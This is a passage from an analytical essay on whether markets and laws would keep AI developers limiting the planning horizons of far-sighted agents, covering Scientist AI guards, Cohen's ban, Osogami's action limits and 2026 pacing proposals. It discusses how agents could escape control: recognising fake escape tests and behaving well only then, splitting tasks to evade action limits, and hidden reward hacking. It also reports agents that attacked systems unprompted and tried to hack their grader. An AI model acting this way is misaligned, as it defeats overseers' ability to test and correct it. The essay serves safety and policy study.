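Commercial pressure will therefore reduce reward hacking, but it will reduce hidden reward hacking much less. It also gives developers less reason to use levers against other dangers. For instance, customers may insist on an off switch without caring whether the agent would make a small sacrifice to avoid being switched off, since nothing in its everyday work would reveal that.

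### Waiting until the danger is serious

Developers may not need the more expensive levers yet. Cohen's argument covers only agents that could take over the world, and Farquhar and colleagues expected the case for MONA to get stronger as AI systems become more capable. A company could sell far-sighted agents now, rely on monitoring, and change its methods before its systems became too strong to correct.

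This would leave fewer developers to persuade. If only three companies could build the strongest systems, and each used a lever with probability 0.95, the probability that all three did would be about 0.86. But the number of companies would grow if others caught up. Cohen counts all the groups that will ever exist, so a company that reaches the same level five years later matters as much as today's leader.

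Somebody also has to recognise when to start using the levers. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment and colleagues later used harder tasks but still found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The gap between benchmarks and companies' internal figures makes the date harder to judge. A developer who relies on the benchmark might give up useful capability years early, while one who relies on failures in everyday work might wait too long.

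The levers would also be hardest to adopt when they were most needed. A strong agent can do more with a long horizon than a weak one can, so its developer gives up more by shortening the horizon. By the time a company has a strong agent, it might also have spent years building products and training methods around final results. Developers could reduce that difficulty by trying the levers on smaller systems first and learning how to build good overseers while mistakes still do little harm.

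OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. In *Research acceleration*, it writes that the benefits of automated research don't make rapid self-improvement a goal in itself, and that going ahead must depend on preserving human control. This leaves room for using levers later, but it doesn't commit the company to any particular one and is much less specific than the target date for the automated researcher.

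### Predictors in place of agents

Companies might avoid the choice between safe and capable agents by using systems that aren't agents. Ordinary software such as spreadsheets only responds to commands, and companies have sold it successfully for decades. Eric Drexler has argued that even very advanced AI could consist of many services that each do a limited job, instead of one agent with its own plans.

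Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a more ambitious alternative, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its first part builds theories that could explain the available data and tracks how uncertain they are. Its second part uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Its designers would train it to explain the world rather than to please people or bring about particular outcomes. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

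A system like this could look far ahead without having a long-term goal. It might estimate that a drug will cause liver damage in ten years, but it would gain nothing from making that forecast come true. This depends on training that actually rewards only explanation. A system that accurately predicts people who read its forecasts would still face the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

Gwern predicts in his essay that such a system will fall behind agents. Defenders of tools reply that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict huge amounts of fixed text, and reinforcement learning adds comparatively little. They expect tools and agents to specialise, with a large predictor doing most of the thinking and a smaller agent acting on its answers. The evidence partly supports both sides. Prediction is still the foundation of language models, but reinforcement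 learning has driven their recent gains in programming and mathematics.

A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, describe the result and ask again. The predictor wouldn't need to have goals of its own. Even if LawZero succeeded, customers who wanted agents could build them on top of its system unless the system refused to answer such questions.

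Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guard. The guard would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This fits a competitive market better than replacing agents does, because a company could keep its far-sighted agent and add the guard.

The guard would have to be very accurate. If it allowed any action with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, a task of 1,000 actions, each just below that limit, could carry a 63 per cent risk of harm. To keep the risk for the whole task below 1 per cent, the limit would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for each action. The guard would also have to recognise steps that were harmless on their own but prepared for a harmful one.

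Stricter limits cause more false alarms. A guard that wrongly blocked one harmless action in a hundred would interrupt a thousand-action task about ten times, and a customer in a hurry might prefer a competitor's agent with a looser guard. The guard would reduce capability less than a short horizon does, but its developer would be just as tempted to loosen it whenever it got in the way.

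## Could rules keep the levers in use?

A law that applied to every developer could keep a lever in use, because no developer could then win customers by dropping it. But lawmakers would first have to turn an assumption of a theorem into a legal category. In a proof, an agent is far-sighted if its discount rate γ is close to 1, but an official would have to decide whether a company's actual system plans too far ahead.

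### A ban on agents that nobody can test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory to help prevent unlawful development.

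An agent can fit the definition without being dangerous. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them. He would relax the ban once people could be confident that a particular design was safe.

Regulators usually deal with this kind of ignorance by testing the product. But to find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it a real opportunity, which it might take, or a fake one, which it might recognise. Suppose half of all advanced designs would escape if they could. If those designs recognise a fake opportunity one time in ten, and behave well only when they do, a design that passes the test has about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they recognise it nine times in ten, the chance is about 47 per cent, barely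 lower than the 50 per cent before the test.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem. Cohen points out that a way of tricking agents could work for years, with hundreds of papers to support it, and then fail on the first agent able to detect the trick.

The ban also needs a definition of "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the computing power and training methods that could produce them. Developers could freely build anything below that level. He calls computing power a crude measure and leaves the threshold open, mentioning figures from the 10²⁰s to the 10³⁰s of operations.

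Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, because Cohen doesn't expect them to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. In 2024 he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of their progress in programming and mathematics, so the exemption would probably cover fewer of today's leading models.

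### A limit on actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares the worry about long-term planning agents but thinks training compute is a poor way to identify them. Much of a modern agent's reasoning ability comes from computation it does while running, which a limit on training would miss. Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in.

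The argument starts from actions that are harmless on their own, such as searching the web or writing a document. A few of them together are not much riskier than one, but nobody can be sure about a sequence of thousands. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries a very low risk of catastrophe, the regulator can allow T. Developers would submit three things:

- a list of the actions the agent may take by itself;
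- the longest sequence it may carry out, and how they count it;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

The regulator doesn't need to know what state the world is in, which is an advantage over safety methods that try to list dangerous states. Nobody knows exactly which states would lead to a global catastrophe, but an agent's actions are easy to record.

Such a limit would rise slowly, as Osogami intends. Raising it from 10 actions to 10,000, one action at a time, would take 9,990 approvals. It would take only 73 if the regulator allowed increases of 10 per cent, and ten if the regulator allowed the limit to double each time.

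The evidence has the same weakness as Cohen's tests. An agent waiting for a better opportunity would behave well in every short sequence, and Osogami acknowledges that an agent might act harmlessly until a particular date. The limit still restricts what the agent can do before somebody looks at its work, but it doesn't shorten the agent's planning horizon. A far-sighted agent with a limit of 50 actions could use those 50 to prepare for the next 50.

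### What an inspector could read

An inspector with access to a developer's training code could look up the discount rate, but would also need to know how long a step lasts to interpret it. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is just over a minute if a step lasts a second and nearly ten weeks if it lasts a day. A law would therefore have to set its limit in hours or days, and define when a step begins and ends.

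A cap on γ would also be easy to get around. Turner and colleagues proved that a designer can offset a lower γ by changing the rewards, so a company could obey a limit of 0.9 and still get the behaviour it had at 0.99.

A more useful question would be how much time passes between an action and the last result that affects its score. Under MONA, the records should show that an overseer scored each step before seeing its results. If the company instead rewards every action in a month-long project according to whether the project succeeded, the training horizon is a month.

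The inspector would have to look beyond the reward code. Suppose a developer trains a model on a week-long task split into seven one-day episodes, and a second model scores the work each evening. If the second model has learned to give high scores to whatever usually leads to success by Sunday, the first model will still learn to prepare on Monday for the end of the week, even though no episode in the records lasts longer than a day.

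A developer could also train a far-sighted agent in one place and train a second model to copy it in another. The second model's records would show only imitation, so an official applying Cohen's exemption would have to check that the imitated examples came from people.

These checks are demanding but feasible if the inspector can see everything. However, they only show what the training rewarded, and a trained model may have learned to plan further ahead than the training rewarded.

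### Short training, long use

The rule is even harder to apply when the long horizon appears only after training. Suppose a company trains a model on single steps and sells it to a shopkeeper, who runs it in a loop to maximise profit over the next year. The shopkeeper's program seems to fit the definition of a long-term planning agent, although the company never designed the model to be one.

A ban on building such agents could cover the shopkeeper too, but it would be difficult to enforce because almost anybody can write a loop. Training a leading model is easier to control because it takes a huge amount of computing power, which governments can monitor. Osogami's limit suits the shopkeeper's case better because it applies to the agent in use. Cohen's rule covers the training that might teach a model multi-step hacks, so a government that wanted to control both training and use would need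 both rules.

Users could try to get around an action limit by splitting the task. If the limit is 50, they could divide 1,000 actions among 20 agents, each of which passes its notes to the next. Osogami would count the connected actions of all the agents as one "action graph", so the total would still be 1,000. This works if one program coordinates the agents or if they report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that help one another without arranging to.

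Two other loopholes depend on what developers count as one action and what they count as supervision. An agent might write a program that sends 1,000 emails and then run it, which could count as one action. Or a person might approve the next 50 actions by clicking a button without reading anything. Osogami expects developers to define actions so that their agents can do useful work, but this also gives developers a reason to define actions broadly. The regulator would have to define both terms.

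### Useful systems in the net

Any rule of this kind will stop some systems that would have done no harm. Cohen accepts this and doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous agents. A program that schedules a factory's repairs over ten years technically fits the definition, but the capability threshold would exempt it because it is far too limited to escape control. The rule might still stop a highly capable agent that managed the development of a new drug, even if that agent had no tendency to seek power.

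The ban could also cover agents that rely on a different lever. An agent trained with DReST doesn't care how long it runs, but if it ran for a year, it would still plan over that year. Developers would have little reason to improve such designs if the law treated them like any other far-sighted agent. Cohen is willing to relax the ban, which partly addresses this problem, but someone would have to decide how much evidence was enough to relax it, without relying on tests that a capable agent could recognise.

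An action limit affects a different set of systems. A robot vacuum cleaner turns and brakes thousands of times in an afternoon, so a limit of 1,000 movements would make it contact its owner several times before it finished cleaning. Osogami would therefore give each type of agent its own limit and count only actions that matter to the risk. That seems workable for a vacuum cleaner, which has few possible actions, but it is much harder for a general assistant that can write and run any program.

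### Rules on pace, tests and design

One way to judge whether a rule keeps a lever in use is to ask what a company with a capable, far-sighted agent would have to change to comply.

| Rule | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planning agents | Shorten the horizon or build a less capable agent |
| Limit on autonomous actions | Make the agent stop for a person after a set number of actions |
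| Training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act | Document the model and meet other obligations |
| Mandatory safety tests | Pass the tests |
| Waiting period | Wait before using the model to improve later ones |

The first two rules govern design, because they limit the agent itself or how it operates. A company could comply with the other three and still keep the long horizon.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Osogami estimates that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took about four times that. The AI Act also mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system and in its criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, but it doesn't cap how far ahead a model may plan.

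California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered certain crimes that an AI committed autonomously. Like the rest of the bill, this provision concerned the damage an AI caused, such as mass casualties or $500 million in losses. Cohen supported the bill's aims but said it wasn't really about losing control of AI.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, people inside and outside the companies pressed mainly for rules on pace. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not ask for limits on design. The statement, which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed, said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted to be able to slow development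 if it ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

State lawmakers went further in September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and three colleagues from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to immediately negotiate a shared pacing framework, with outside parties to verify it. They did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation, but thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

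The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. They also tried to hack into the program that graded their work, the kind of behaviour the tampering results describe. A designer might respond by protecting the grader or by changing what the agents have reason to want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing progress to give companies time to make their models safe, and bringing in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

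Those evaluators could also be useful for rules on design, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. An evaluator could check when overseers gave their scores and which results affected them, but couldn't make a company change its methods. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious penalties back them. Karpf also asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

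The US government preferred a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding.

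A company that promises to keep its agents' horizons short can later withdraw that promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous models. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait and had delayed its next model.

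Critics mostly objected that this was too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

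Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone isn't enough, because it doesn't fully correct companies' incentives.

Extra time could still help keep the levers in use indirectly. A developer who needs three months to build good overseers for MONA falls less far behind if its rivals have to slow down too. An agency with the power to block models could help more directly if it decided that training a very capable agent over long horizons was an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. An agency might find it easier to judge a training horizon, which leaves traces in a company's records, than a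 general claim that a model is safe.
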